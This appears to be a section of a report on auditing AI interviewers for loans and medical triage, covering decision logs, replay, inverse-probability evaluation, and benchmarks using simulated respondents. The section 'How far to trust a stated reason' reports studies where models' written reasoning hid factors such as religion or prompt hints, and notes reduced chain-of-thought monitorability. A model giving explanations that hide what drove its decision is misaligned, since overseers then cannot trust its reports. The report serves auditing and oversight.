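| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interview and turn | L-20417, question 9 of at most 12 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, prompt 31, question pool 12, stopping rule 5 |
| Random seed | 48213 |
| Records looked up | Bank statements, January to November: income from $900 to $4,100 a month |
| Predicted, not asked | Rent of $1,150, from the postcode average; counted in the score |
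| Chance of repayment before | 60% |
| Candidate 1 | Signed future work: expected gain 0.118 bits, 90% chance of selection |
| Candidate 2 | Late phone bill in the past year: 0.071 bits, 5% |
| Candidate 3 | Savings worth a month's rent: 0.029 bits, 5% |
| Question asked | "Do you have any signed contracts for work that hasn't started yet?" |
| Prompted by | Irregular income in the bank statements |
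| Answer | "Yes, one with a hotel, from 1 March." Stored as: yes |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 |
| Chance of repayment after | 82% |
| Next step | Stop and accept: above the 80% limit, all required topics covered |

A reviewer can check the arithmetic. A 60 percent chance means odds of 1.5, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 4.5, or an 82 percent chance. The entry also shows that the decision was close. If the system had asked about phone bills instead, even a favourable answer would have raised the chance to only 71 percent, and the interview would have continued. The score also includes a rent figure that the borrower never confirmed.

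The versions field covers more than the model. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that a system's tools, memory, document retrieval and coordinating software can all affect its performance. They also want evaluators to specify the allowed actions, the stopping rule, the sources of randomness and what the system carries over between sessions. For example, if a lender's system keeps a borrower's application from last year, it may question that borrower differently this year.

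The scores of rejected questions are easy to save when the system already calculates them, as MoBayes and MedClarify (Wong and colleagues) do. If a system has no explicit scores, provisional verdicts from a separate copy of the model can stand in for its beliefs, but the log should label them as an outside estimate.

The "prompted by" field is useful because a chronological log doesn't show which earlier facts led to a question. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that recovers these links from the logs of web search agents. It draws a graph connecting each search to the earlier results that contributed to it, and marks anything that came from neither the original question nor a search result. The program's links agreed well with 100 graphs drawn by people (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Scores based on the graphs were also better at predicting which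 final answers were correct than a language model given the raw log. Interviews may be harder to trace than searches, but the same method could flag a question about a dismissal that neither the applicant nor any record had mentioned.

Finally, the log should keep the respondent's exact words beside the stored value. In *Dynamic benchmarking framework for LLM-based conversational data capture*, Aluffi, Zietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent that filled in 20 fields of a loan application. Some simulated borrowers gave vague answers, such as "mid-five-figure" for their income. When the agent couldn't ask follow-up questions, it marked 55 percent of these borrowers' fields as unclear. When it had to keep asking until everything was clear, it left no fields marked unclear, but only 60 percent of its 20 interviews produced a fully correct form. A reviewer with only the stored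 values would see no sign of doubt in the other eight forms.

### What replay can and can't show

Replay means giving the system the recorded answers again. With the same versions and seed, it should choose the same questions and reach the same verdict. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or part of the system has changed.

Language models make exact replay difficult. A model on shared servers can produce different text from the same input and seed, and the provider may retire the version a lender used. The log should therefore contain everything the model produced, including its rejected questions, so that an auditor can at least recheck the later steps.

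Replay is less useful for testing a change to the system, such as a new selection rule. It works only until the new rule picks a question that the old one didn't ask, because the log has no answer to that question and every later step depends on it. If the new rule has a 10 percent chance of picking a different question at each turn, only about 35 percent of ten-question interviews can be replayed to the end. Both rules ask the same questions in those interviews, so replaying them can't show whether the new rule is better.

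Sometimes the log contains the answer because the old system asked the same question later. An auditor can use that answer if it is a plain fact, such as a start date, but the order of the questions may have affected an answer about motives or feelings. A bank statement or a phone call to the borrower may also supply a missing answer.

Simulated respondents avoid the problem. *PCQC* (2026) describes a training method for medical interviewers in which the system proposes several questions at the same point in a conversation. A simulated patient with access to the whole case answers all of them, so the developer can compare the questions directly, although the conversation continues with only one. A real log doesn't contain answers to the questions that weren't asked, and asking a language model to guess what the borrower would have said would only add another predicted answer.

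### Small random variations

A developer can prepare for such comparisons by having the system choose some questions at random. In the log entry above, the system asked its highest-scoring question with a probability of 90 percent and each of the other two with a probability of 5 percent. Because the log contains these probabilities, an auditor can estimate what would have happened under a different rule for choosing questions.

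Take a simpler system that asks question A 90 percent of the time and question B 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 interviews, it asks A 900 times and 450 of those applicants pass. It asks B 100 times and 60 pass. The inverse-probability estimate gives each interview a weight of one divided by the probability of the question the applicant received:

$$\text{pass rate if everyone got B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{those who got B}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

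Here *n* is the total number of interviews, *yᵢ* is 1 if applicant *i* passed and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the recorded probability that this applicant would get B. The 60 passes with B each count for 10, which gives 600 in 1,000, or 60 percent. The 450 passes with A each count for 1/0.9, which gives 50 percent.

The 95 percent margin of error for the 10-point gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{900}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx 0.10$$

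or about 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 interviews with B. Asking each question 500 times would reduce the margin to about 6 points. If B's share stays at 10 percent, the lender needs 4,000 interviews to reduce it to 5 points.

In this example, the weighted pass rates equal the raw ones because everyone had the same chance of getting B. Weighting matters when the chances differ. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are salaried and get B 10 percent of the time, while the other half are freelancers and get it 50 percent of the time. Whichever question they get, 70 percent of the salaried applicants and 40 percent of the freelancers pass. The raw pass rates are 59 percent with A and 45 percent with B, so B looks harmful. After weighting, both are 55 percent, which is correct because the choice of question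 makes no difference.

A higher pass rate doesn't make B the better question, because B may let more unsuitable people through. To compare accuracy, the auditor has to count correct verdicts instead of passes. That requires an expert's opinion or a later outcome, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The method also works poorly for rules that change many questions. Suppose a new rule would pick the question that had a 10 percent chance of being asked at three separate points. Only about 1 interview in 1,000 will have gone that way by chance, and that interview gets a weight of 1,000. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the general formula and warns that its results vary widely when the two rules differ a lot. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias, so testing one change at a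 time is usually better.

Every question that an auditor may want to evaluate needs some chance of being asked. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) compared ways for a learning system to try options. Simple random choice allowed accurate estimates of other rules, while more efficient methods gave biased estimates because they stopped trying some options. If a system has no randomness, an auditor can still use interviews in which two questions had almost the same score, because the choice between them was nearly arbitrary. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) developed a method for logs with little or no randomness and used it to evaluate an online platform's coupons.

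The developer should record the probabilities as the system makes each choice. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to estimate them afterwards for a health coach that chose when to use tools, such as a web search. Their estimates for those choices were off by about 16 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, a true probability of 10 percent could be estimated as 26 percent, which would reduce the weight from 10 to about 4. Their trial shows that the method can be used on real conversations, but it had only seven users, and they make no claim about the effects of a rule over a whole conversation.

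### Whether randomising is acceptable

Randomising gives some people a question the system ranks as second-best. In the log entry, this reduces the expected information from that question by an average of 0.007 bits, or about 6 percent. Nine in ten borrowers lose nothing, but someone with a signed contract may be asked about phone bills and never have a chance to mention the contract.

On the other hand, a language model that writes its own questions already varies them by chance, so someone who restarts an interview can get different questions, but its developer doesn't record the probabilities. Some adaptive exams also pick at random from the few best questions, for security. Choosing at random between questions of nearly equal value and recording the probabilities is therefore no less fair than what many systems do now, and it lets others find out which questions work badly.

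That argument doesn't cover large differences. A random draw should never cause a patient to miss a question about chest pain or an applicant to miss a required topic. A designer can restrict the draw to questions whose scores are close, which would rule out the savings question in the log entry. The designer can also have the system ask the question that the draw displaced before it refuses anyone. The log should then store the provisional verdict from before that extra question. Otherwise, the comparison would no longer measure the effect of the draw.

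Another option is to ask both questions in a random order and reach a provisional verdict after the first. Nobody misses a question, although everyone's interview becomes longer. Licensing exams use a related method when they mix unscored trial questions into a real exam. In a diagnosis, however, it would be wrong to ignore an alarming answer just because the question was included as a test. Respondents should know beforehand that chance affects some of the questions. A hospital that randomises for research will usually need ethical approval.

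### How far to trust a stated reason

A language model can give a reason for every question it asks, for example that it asked about debts because the borrower's income was irregular. These explanations are easy to read and log, but they may leave out what actually led to the question.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this for verdicts in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models applications for loans, jobs and university places, changed one attribute at a time, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited that attribute as a factor. In 2,500 loan applications, a sentence indicating a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. For two applications with identical finances, it called the borrower's debt an insurmountable concern in one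 and said in the other that the borrower's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

Other experiments give the model a hint and check whether it admits using it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which models usually adopted an answer suggested in the prompt, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. The paper notes a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem, but still concludes that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's decision without further checks.

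A model's explanations of its answers contain some information about how it will answer similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had one model predict how another would answer a slightly changed version of a case it had already answered, such as one with a patient of a different age. Providing the second model's explanation of its original answer improved the predictions for all 18 models tested and eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the errors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people too.

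But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should swerve into four women or continue towards four men. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Explanations that are useful on average can therefore be badly wrong for an individual borrower who challenges a refusal.

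Longer reasoning doesn't solve this, because a reader can't easily tell which parts of it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), two steps in a model's solution to a geometry problem both began by raising the possibility of a mistake. Only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, raising it from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that judged the text were poor at identifying the important steps. Asking a model to explain why each step is necessary may not help either. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), that instruction raised the share of steps that DeepSeek-V3.2's answer depended on only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

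The buyer of an AI system often doesn't see its full reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models on 22 human rights cases. OpenAI charged for thousands of words of hidden reasoning but returned at most a summary, which was empty in 7 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the prompt.

Written reasoning isn't clearly more reliable in newer models. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. Anthropic's own tests suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common in its more powerful models, though it still occurs. None of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes a full set of tests of whether a model's reasoning reflects what it does.

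All of this research concerns answers and verdicts, not the choice of interview questions. I see no obvious reason to expect explanations of questions to be more reliable, so an auditor should test them. The test that changes one cue partway through an interview works here too. If the system's stated reason for asking about debts is irregular income, the auditor can make the income regular. If debts come up just as often, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive. The auditor should also change facts that are missing from the explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues have a program that generates such facts and edits the applications automatically. They say it can measure outcomes other than approval, so it could measure how often the system asks about debt.

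The log should still include the model's stated reasons for its questions, recorded as model output. If a model writes that it asked about an applicant's family because of the applicant's accent, that is a serious warning. But an auditor can't conclude that the accent had no effect just because the model didn't mention it.

### Who should see the record

A complete log of an exam is hard to publish because the exam's owner has to protect the questions. Suppose each candidate answers 10 questions drawn at random from a bank of 300. If candidates received their transcripts, 20 of them could together reconstruct about half of the bank. If each log also listed two rejected questions per turn, they could reconstruct 88 percent. The owner can replace the wording of the questions with code numbers in the candidate's copy and let an auditor read the originals under a confidentiality agreement.

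Vendors may also object that their prompts and scores are trade secrets. AI developers make a similar argument about raw reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders instead of the public, and note that developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The same arrangement would suit interview vendors, because trade secrecy may justify not publishing a prompt but doesn't justify withholding the log from every independent reviewer.

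A fuller log also holds more private information about the respondent. A rejected question about pregnancy can reveal that the system had inferred a possible pregnancy. Predicted answers may be wrong and still do harm if they leak, and bank statements can contain details about a borrower's family. Instead of copying each document into the log, the developer can store a reference to it and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The developer can also keep names in a separate file and delete most of the data once the time for a challenge has passed. Auditors can't replay the interview after that deletion, so the lender should finish its own checks first.

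Applicants may also tailor their answers to what they learn. If a lender published its complete question tree, borrowers could work out which answers lead to a quick approval. The harm depends on the question. Telling people that a signed contract counts in their favour does little harm if they have to produce the contract, and it helps honest borrowers who wouldn't have thought to mention it. But publishing the answer key to a reasoning test would make the test useless. Lenders and employers can therefore disclose topics and criteria while protecting the wording of questions that have right answers. Secrecy also puts some applicants at a disadvantage, because those who can afford coaching or know previous candidates will learn much of the tree anyway.

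### What exam bodies, medical companies and interview vendors disclose

Exam bodies disclose the most about their rules. NCSBN publishes the measurement model behind the nursing exam, the share of questions for each subject and the exact conditions for ending the exam. *A Framework for the Development of Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Thompson and Weiss, 2011) describes about 40 years of research on how such exams select questions, limit their use and decide when to end, so outsiders can judge whether a method is sound. The questions in current use remain secret. A candidate who fails the nursing exam gets a report on each subject area, but can't check whether the computer chose suitable questions.

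Medical software makers vary more in how much they publish. Infermedica has published the size of Symptomate's knowledge base, the aim of its selection rule and usage statistics. That is enough to understand the method but not to work out why a patient got one question instead of another. Löwe and Löwe, however, published all the rules of the symptom checker for dogs and cats.

Published studies of AI job interviewers usually describe the stages or the set questions. None of those described here includes a rule for choosing follow-up questions or a log of the questions the system rejected. Some vendors may keep such logs privately, but others may have nothing to disclose, because the model wrote each follow-up directly and nobody saved the alternatives.

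A common standard may help. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard with requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. It had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet complete, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The standard covers AI systems in general, and the legal duties to keep logs are also general, so the buyer should list the fields needed for an interview in the contract. Before signing, the buyer can ask the vendor to run a test interview, hand over the complete log and replay it while the buyer watches.

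## Scoring the whole interview on benchmarks and simulated people

A complete log lets an auditor check one interview, but a buyer choosing between two systems needs scores over many. Two systems can match on the obvious score, the share of correct verdicts, and still treat people very differently.

Suppose 100 simulated patients each go through two interviews with system X, opening with a different true symptom each time. X reaches the right verdict both times for 80 patients, once for 10 and never for 10. With the same patients, system Y is right both times for 72, once for 26 and never for 2. Each system gives 170 right verdicts out of 200, so both are 85 percent accurate. But the opening symptom affects whether the verdict is right for 26 patients with Y and only 10 with X. The margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 10 points, so 100 patients are enough to detect it.

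Y's results are almost exactly what chance would produce if every patient had a 15 percent risk of a wrong verdict in each interview. X's errors are concentrated in fewer people, with 10 patients accounting for 20 of its 30 wrong verdicts. An auditor should find out who those 10 are, because they may share a dialect or have an illness that the question pool doesn't cover.

Y has an advantage over X if a clinic interviews everyone twice and sends patients with conflicting verdicts to a doctor. If a system that is wrong twice gives the same wrong verdict both times, Y gives matching verdicts for 74 patients and is right about 72 of them, or 97 percent. X gives matching verdicts for 90 and is right about 80, or 89 percent. The second interview exposes most of Y's mistakes but few of X's. But if the clinic can interview each patient only once, Y's verdict for a quarter of patients depends on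 which symptom they mention first.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right verdicts, with each kind of error counted separately | Minimum for serious errors |
| Calibration | Gap between stated certainty and the share of right verdicts | Minimum if certainty decides when to stop or refer |
| Cost of having to ask | Accuracy with the full record minus accuracy in interviews | To locate faults |
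| Coverage | Share of the decisive facts that the interview brought out | Minimum for topics that could reverse a verdict |
| Stability | Share of people whose verdict changes with the opening | Minimum in clear cases |
| Burden | Questions, minutes, private questions and dropouts | Trade off, up to a limit |
| Recovery | Share of wrong early verdicts that are right by the end | Minimum where the early error is dangerous |

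Accuracy results should have a separate line for cases the system refers to a human. Otherwise, a vendor can raise the accuracy figure by making the system refer every hard case.

To measure calibration, the auditor groups verdicts by the certainty the system reported and compares each group's average certainty with the share that were right:

$$\text{calibration gap}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{certainty}_k-\text{share right}_k\right|$$

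Here *nₖ* is the number of verdicts in group *k* and *n* is the total. If a system is right on 85 of 100 verdicts given with 95 percent certainty and 70 of 100 given with 75 percent certainty, the gap is 7.5 percentage points. A language model's stated confidence may be useless for this purpose. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 percent of 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed.

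To measure how much accuracy a system loses by having to ask for information, the auditor runs the same judge on the full record and in an interview. In a third run, the auditor gives the judge a list, in plain sentences, of the facts that the interview collected. This shows where the loss occurs. If accuracy is 90 percent with the full record, 78 percent with the list and 70 percent in the interview, the system loses 12 points by failing to collect facts and 8 by handling the conversation badly. The full record should contain only facts that the system could have obtained by asking. Otherwise, the measured loss will include facts that it had no way to collect, such as the result of a blood test that nobody had done yet.

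Coverage is better measured by how many decisive facts the interview finds than by how many fields it fills. Mohamed and colleagues count how many of 24 fields in a patient's record the interview fills, and their most accurate model filled few of them. To find the decisive facts, the auditor removes one fact at a time from the full record, reruns the judge several times and notes which removals change the verdict. This misses facts that can substitute for each other. If a payslip and a signed contract would each be enough for a loan, removing either one changes nothing, so the auditor should also remove related facts together.

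The order test measures stability, after subtracting the changes that occur by chance alone. Stability means little without accuracy, since a system that refuses everyone is perfectly stable. An average isn't enough to measure burden, because one applicant in twenty may get 40 questions even when the median is 10.

To measure recovery, the auditor starts interviews from true but misleading facts and records a provisional verdict after, say, three questions. If 60 of those verdicts are wrong and the system corrects 36 of them by the end, the recovery rate is 60 percent. The auditor should also count right verdicts that turned wrong, because a system choosing at random between two verdicts would correct half of its wrong provisional verdicts. To compare two systems, the auditor should give both the same first three questions and answers. If each system chose its own questions, the one with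 better provisional verdicts would have only its hardest cases to recover from.

### What a buyer can trade

A single weighted total hides the most important trade-offs. Suppose a buyer scores each system by taking its percentage of correct verdicts and subtracting one point per question. A system that is right 90 percent of the time after 12 questions scores 78, and one that is right 86 percent of the time after 6 questions scores 80. The second system scores higher even if all its extra mistakes are missed heart attacks.

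The buyer should set minimum requirements first and compare only the systems that meet them. For triage, these would include a maximum rate of missed emergencies, and the system would have to check for every warning sign before telling anyone to stay at home. A lender might require that the way the interview opens almost never changes the verdict on a clear case. A system should meet each requirement for every group it serves. Among the systems that pass, the buyer can reasonably accept a few more questions for better accuracy, or some instability in verdicts near the threshold for a shorter interview.

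Checking that a system meets a minimum also takes enough test cases. If it misses none of 30 varied emergencies, that shows only that its true miss rate is probably below 10 percent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 percent takes about 300 emergencies with no misses.

The accuracy a model loses when it has to ask questions is a poor target, because a weak judge has little accuracy to lose. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 lost the least of the models with published figures for both formats, dropping about 13 points from 33 to 20 percent. HuatuoGPT lost 25 points but was still far more accurate than Phi-4 in interviews.

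### From fixed files to simulated consultations

For years, medical benchmarks consisted of exam questions that gave the model every relevant fact at once. AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD were early attempts to replace them with consultations. According to Kesmen and colleagues, both pair a doctor model with a simulated patient and score the final diagnosis. Later benchmarks reused the format, and CLIMB took its patient instructions from AgentClinic. Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark (2025) added a price for the visits and tests that a system requests. This accounts for part of their burden and stops a system from winning by ordering everything.

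*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* studied the same weakness outside medicine. Its experiments split tasks such as coding across several messages instead of giving models everything at once. Kesmen and colleagues cite it for the finding that models lose accuracy as conversations get longer, and for a wider pattern of asking too few questions, asking vague ones and finishing early.

Mohamed and colleagues' benchmark, MedRoundsQA, allows a closer comparison because it tests models on the same 1,387 cases by having them either read the record or interview the patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when models had to interview the patient. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 67 to 32 percent. Newer models have the problem too. In CLIMB, Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the exact condition of 76 percent of single-condition patients from the full record but only 22 percent by asking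 questions.

Scores on fixed files are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how well they will do in interviews. For 12 of the 15 models in MedRoundsQA, the rankings on full records and in interviews have a correlation of about 0.8. A buyer could therefore use full records to eliminate weak models, but not to choose between models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat HuatuoGPT on full records, 64 to 61 percent, but lost to it in interviews, 25 to 36 percent.

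### The ChatGPT Health test

One of the most widely reported tests of AI triage used fixed case files. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in the week of its launch. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool chose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it chose a less urgent option.

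Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, the tool missed none of 128. The study therefore found a serious weakness in at least one kind of case, but the 52 percent error rate is not an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

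The design did not let the tool ask questions. The prompt, printed in the study's supplement, required a single-letter answer and said that if the tool would normally ask clarifying questions, it should "still choose the best TRIAGE option". Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format excludes the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. They argue that their test was still lenient, because real users leave out symptoms that the written cases included.

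The ban on questions can't explain all the errors. Eighteen of the 33 came from versions that included test results, which left less to ask about. The asthma error looks like a fault in judging evidence, because the tool's response mentioned the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The most detailed reply is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested six other models on the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations. Some runs used the original wording, and others used a message written as a patient might write it. The models answered either with one letter or in their own words, and two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

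| Message | Answer | Acceptable verdicts, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the rate of missed emergencies. For every "miss" in the patient-style free-text answers, the judges classed the advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, for example, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Of all the patient-style free-text answers, 60 percent made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37 percent contained a direct question.

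Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health in this reply, so they can't show that its errors came from the format. In an earlier version, they argued that natural conversation improves triage. They withdrew that as a general claim after the larger experiment, because free-text answers to patient-style messages did slightly worse. They also report that the physician who audited their results didn't agree that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. That disagreement about the right answer matters more to the 52 percent figure than the ban on questions does, since most of the errors were in the asthma case.

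OpenAI has said that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that people use such tools for triage regardless of the disclaimer.

Neither experiment shows what would have happened next in a conversation. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) comes closer by revealing each case in up to three stages and scoring the action that the model recommends after each one. Sometimes the right action is to ask for more information. When 11 models were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, only 33.5 percent of their answers at those points asked for more. As in MediQ, the models often did not ask even though they were free to.

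The true share of answers containing a question was probably higher. The benchmark gives each answer one label, so a reply that recommends a doctor's visit and ends with a question may count as a recommendation. The instruction to be action-oriented may also have discouraged questions. But Hua and colleagues have a good reason for scoring strictly, because someone who feels faint may never reach questions at the end of a long reply. In their example, a reply to a dizzy user gives self-care tips, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asks what is wrong.

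Newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

### How far simulated people resemble real ones

Comparing X with Y requires interviewing the same person twice without them remembering the first interview, which is only possible with a simulated person. Testers can also run thousands of simulated interviews overnight, and nobody loses a loan or misses treatment because of a mistake. But the score partly reflects the simulation rather than the system being tested.

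In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one customer service agent built on GPT-4o and changed only the language model that played the customer. The agent completed 67 percent of 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A buyer comparing two agents could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in the agents' quality.

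Mohamed and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they swapped the model that played the patient, with diagnostic accuracy changing by no more than 2 points. Their test used only 100 cases, so it can't rule out a difference of several points. The effect may also be smaller because their simulated patients answer from a fixed record and say they don't know when it contains no answer. A simulated customer with a goal has to decide what to request and when to object, so more of its behavior depends on the model used.

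Seshadri and colleagues then had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by whether the agent had succeeded in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of five trial runs with a simulated customer. The agent's success rate across the levels therefore averaged 50 percent with simulated customers. With people in the United States it averaged 45 percent, but at individual levels the two rates differed by an average of 15 points. With people, the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39 percent of the time on tasks at the 60 percent level.

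Chance explains some of the first discrepancy, but not the drop from 60 to 39. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks had failed only by chance.

The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The agent succeeded in 51 percent of tasks with speakers of standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American English. The average gap between simulation and reality was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second, so a developer who tested only with simulated customers would have had less accurate results for the group the agent served worse.

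Part of the explanation is that language models simulate users who are easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same tasks. The models behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. In a loan interview, a simulated borrower like this would mention the signed contract unprompted, so the test wouldn't reveal that the system doesn't ask about future income.

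The designer can make simulated people more difficult to interview. Aluffi and colleagues' loan agent got 60 percent of forms fully right with vague simulated borrowers and all of them right with clear ones. In MedRoundsQA, changing a patient's apparent education from the highest level to the lowest, with the medical facts fixed, lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points. Communication style therefore affects scores, but these results don't show how vague real borrowers are, so the loan agent's 60 percent is no better a forecast of its performance with them than its 100 percent.

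Simulated people may also fail to react to the questions themselves. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* describes a 1997 Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. When pollsters asked about Clinton first, 50 percent of respondents called him honest, and when they asked about Gore first, 57 percent did. Gore's figure was 68 percent when his name came first and 60 percent when it came second. In the paper's own test, a small language model answered pairs of yes-or-no questions. For 17 of 18 pairs, it was almost certain of one answer, so it didn't reproduce the spread of opinion found in the poll. The finding covers only one small model forced to answer yes or no. In a housing survey, other models changed their answers with question order when people didn't, so a simulation can react too little or too much to question order.

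The most worrying comparison for triage is in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios, most with a chatbot's help, and repeated the exercise with language models in place of the people. The simulated participants chose the right level of care 57 percent of the time and the real ones about 43 percent. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated participants were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, while real people's results varied.

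The simulation was little better at identifying which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated participants did 10 points better, real ones did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing care and no better at naming the illness. The three chatbots date from 2024, and the participants made the final choice themselves. A system that gives the verdict itself doesn't rely on people to make that choice, but it still depends on what they tell it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition.

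A simulated person can seem realistic and still favor one interviewer. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent friendlier feedback. Three existing sets of checks missed this, even though it changed the agents' scores and rankings. A similar bias could arise by accident if a patient model volunteers more information to an interviewer from the same developer. An auditor can test every interviewer with every patient model and look for pairs that do unusually well together.

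As in the order test, a program should look up the facts. The auditor should use at least two language models to phrase them, include respondents who are vague, mistaken or reluctant, and report the results for each kind of respondent separately. If system X beats system Y when one model plays the patient but loses when another does, the benchmark doesn't show which system is better.

### Does an interactive test need its own rules?

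In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan and colleagues argue that testers can't simply add a conversation and then apply an old scoring method. They divide any evaluation into the evidence it accepts and the procedure for judging that evidence. In an exam, the evidence is the final answer. When a system acts over time, its earlier actions affect what it sees next, so the evidence has to include everything the system saw and did, in order. The scoring procedure has to assess how the system reached its result, including its risks, its costs and whether it corrected its mistakes.

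They mapped a selection of existing benchmarks and found that many record the process but score only the final result. They want results, process and risk reported separately, and they want tests to include misleading information and changing conditions. They also ask testers to check whether a conclusion still holds with a different simulator or judge.

The example of X and Y supports giving separate scores, and Seshadri and colleagues' results support varying the simulator. The dispute over ChatGPT Health supports publishing the exact procedure. Critics could test the effect of the answer format only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their prompts and cases.

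But Bean and colleagues' simulated consultations were interactive, and they still predicted real results poorly, so adding a conversation doesn't by itself make a test more valid. Xuan and colleagues themselves warn about artefacts of simulation, but they wrote a position paper and didn't test whether benchmarks built on their principles predict real performance better than others. The principles are a sensible list of things to report, but a buyer can't take them as proof that a benchmark following them is accurate.

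Xuan and colleagues don't count a dialogue as interactive if its later messages are fixed in advance. This excludes CARE-Bench, where the next instalment arrives whatever the model says. CARE-Bench is therefore unsuitable for measuring how well a model chooses its questions, but it is still useful for measuring whether a model recognises that it doesn't know enough, and it avoids the quirks of a simulated patient. They accept this in principle, since they say the right test depends on the claim it has to support.

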